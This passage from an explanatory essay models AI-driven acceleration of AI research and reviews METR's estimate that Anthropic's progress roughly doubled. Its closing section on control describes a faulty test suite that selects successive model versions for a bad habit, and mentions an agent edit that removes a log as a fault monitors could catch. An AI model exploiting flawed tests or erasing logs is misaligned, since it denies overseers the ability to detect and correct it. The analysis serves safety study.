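|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years |

With r = 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. With r = 0.7, progress slows even though no person is delaying it. Full automation of research is therefore compatible with every shape in the table above, so Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone.

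The calculation assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If limited chips mean that doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a factor of only √2, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. The doublings then get shorter only if r exceeds 2. With r = 1, each would take 1.41 times as long as the last.

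No one yet knows how tight this limit is. Better software reduces the computing that some experiments need, and a good researcher may need fewer experiments. But an idea that works only in very large models has to be tested on one. One attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

Estimates of r are no firmer. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected for the staff of leading laboratories run from twofold to threefold growth a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year. Suppose, then, that research effort has tripled each year. Published estimates of efficiency growth give:

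| Efficiency growth per year | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole process | 2.1 |

(Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text.) These values fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from them whether the doublings would get shorter. The threefold growth in effort is also a guess, since the companies don't publish how much computing power they use to run AI researchers. If that computing power has grown faster than everything else, the true values of r are lower.

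### A loop that speeds things up without sustaining itself

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues work with a more general condition. Call the strength of the feedback loop φ. Then

φ = r × a × b,

where a is the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a 1% rise in AI capability, and b is the percentage rise in capability that follows from a 1% rise in software efficiency. If b stays roughly constant, acceleration sustains itself when φ is above 1. Forethought's case of full automation without bottlenecks is the one where a × b = 1, so φ equals r.

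To estimate φ, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since the launch of coding agents. If φ is the ratio of the estimated gain to the required gain, it is about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though apparently getting stronger, and they stress how uncertain both the model and the data are.

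A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that growth in staff and chips alone would improve software at a rate g₀, and that the loop adds φ times the actual rate g. Then g = g₀ + φg, so

g = g₀ / (1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5, progress settles at twice the rate it would have without the loop. With φ = 0.8 it is five times as fast, and with φ = 0.9 ten times. So a company could double its pace by using AI and still be well short of a process that accelerates by itself. But as φ gets close to 1, small improvements in AI's usefulness to researchers greatly increase the speed of progress.

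Even a φ above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training where results are easy to check, then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, if programs already use 50% of the chips' capacity, they can become at most twice as fast.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR and gave it internal data that no outsider had seen, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took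 no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

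That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two more of METR's reservations, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterward look like acceleration.

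A faster pace is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the estimate means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

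The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports far higher estimates from staff. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. The answers could also be honest and still fit a doubling, because a researcher may finish the coding 12 times faster and then wait just as long as before for an experiment.

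Another estimate uses the amount of code written. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Even if research output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double it. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code today is worth as much as a line from before 2025. Agents can write long-winded code, and they make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him.

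Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team also had some disagreements. The public evidence supports the claim that progress is faster than before fairly well, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that it is about twice as fast, mostly because of AI.

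### A threshold at two

Anthropic uses a twofold speedup in its research as a marker in its reporting, so small differences around that number look important. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had less confidence in this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

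METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

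Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration rose as newer models entered the data. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, though Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5x. In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7x. METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

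No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a company that waits until it is sure the figure exceeds two will act late, possibly by many months, while one that acts as soon as two is plausible would have acted in August. A threshold of two therefore needs a rule specifying which end of the interval has to exceed two.

### Will the pace keep rising?

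The figures for the past year fit either a one-time doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress or a pace that keeps doubling every year. Over the next three years, a one-time doubling would produce six years' worth of progress at the old pace, while a pace that starts at double and doubles again each year would produce 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8).

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that recent forecasts have tended to be too low, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic also removed the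 analysis of the bottlenecks, the part that would matter most for predicting what comes next.

Extrapolating the share of research that AI leads is less informative, because that share can't exceed 100%, and once it gets there, the pace depends on r and on the supply of experiments. So far, experiments with self-improving agents give little support for a runaway process. For example, when Weco let the agent it had discovered do the improving, the final grades were no better.

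The sceptics' best argument is that AI could become extraordinarily good at optimising code, and thus at raising its scores on well-specified tasks, while its usefulness in medicine or management improved at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't rule out such a gap. Peter Bentley's objection that a system would have to enhance its hardware and test its results in the real world supports the same argument, since faster progress in software doesn't by itself speed up a chip factory or a clinical trial.

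But this doubt is only partly reassuring about safety, because breaking into computer systems is also a well-specified task whose results are easy to check. A narrow acceleration could quickly increase the danger of such attacks even if economic growth barely changed.

### What speed does to control

Take again the engineers who needed 20 days to discover that their new test suite rewarded a bad habit. If the loop accepts a new version every five days, four versions are selected for the habit before anyone corrects the suite. If AI makes the loop ten times faster and the engineers still need 20 days, 40 versions are. When each version adds an error e, the loop accepts v versions a day, and a correction takes T days, the accumulated error is

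e × v × T.

This assumes that the errors all point in the same direction, as they tend to when a faulty test favours the same fault every time. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, so their total would grow with the square root of the number of versions, and a loop ten times as fast would accumulate about 3.2 times the error in the same time.

The agent also becomes more capable while people are still looking for the fault. If r = 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the ninth takes about three weeks, and later ones are shorter still. If a fault appears at the start of the ninth doubling and engineers need two months to find and repair it, efficiency will have doubled more than four times by then, to over 16 times its level when the fault appeared. The people who installed the standard had tested it on a much weaker system, which may never have been able to exploit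 the fault.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. But a faster loop isn't necessarily less safe, because only the product of v and T matters in the formula. If AI monitors cut the time to find a fault from 20 days to two, a loop ten times as fast would accumulate no more error than before. AI can probably do this for faults that software can recognise, such as an edit that removes a log. Finding a wrong standard quickly is much harder, because someone has to notice that the score no longer measures what people want, and an AI that makes that judgement needs checking too.

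Otherwise, people can slow the loop to the speed at which they can correct it, which is the purpose of Amodei's proposed speed limit. To enforce a limit, they would need to know how fast the loop is running, and measuring that takes time. METR's assessment took about eleven weeks. If its estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved as much in those weeks as they used to in twenty-two.
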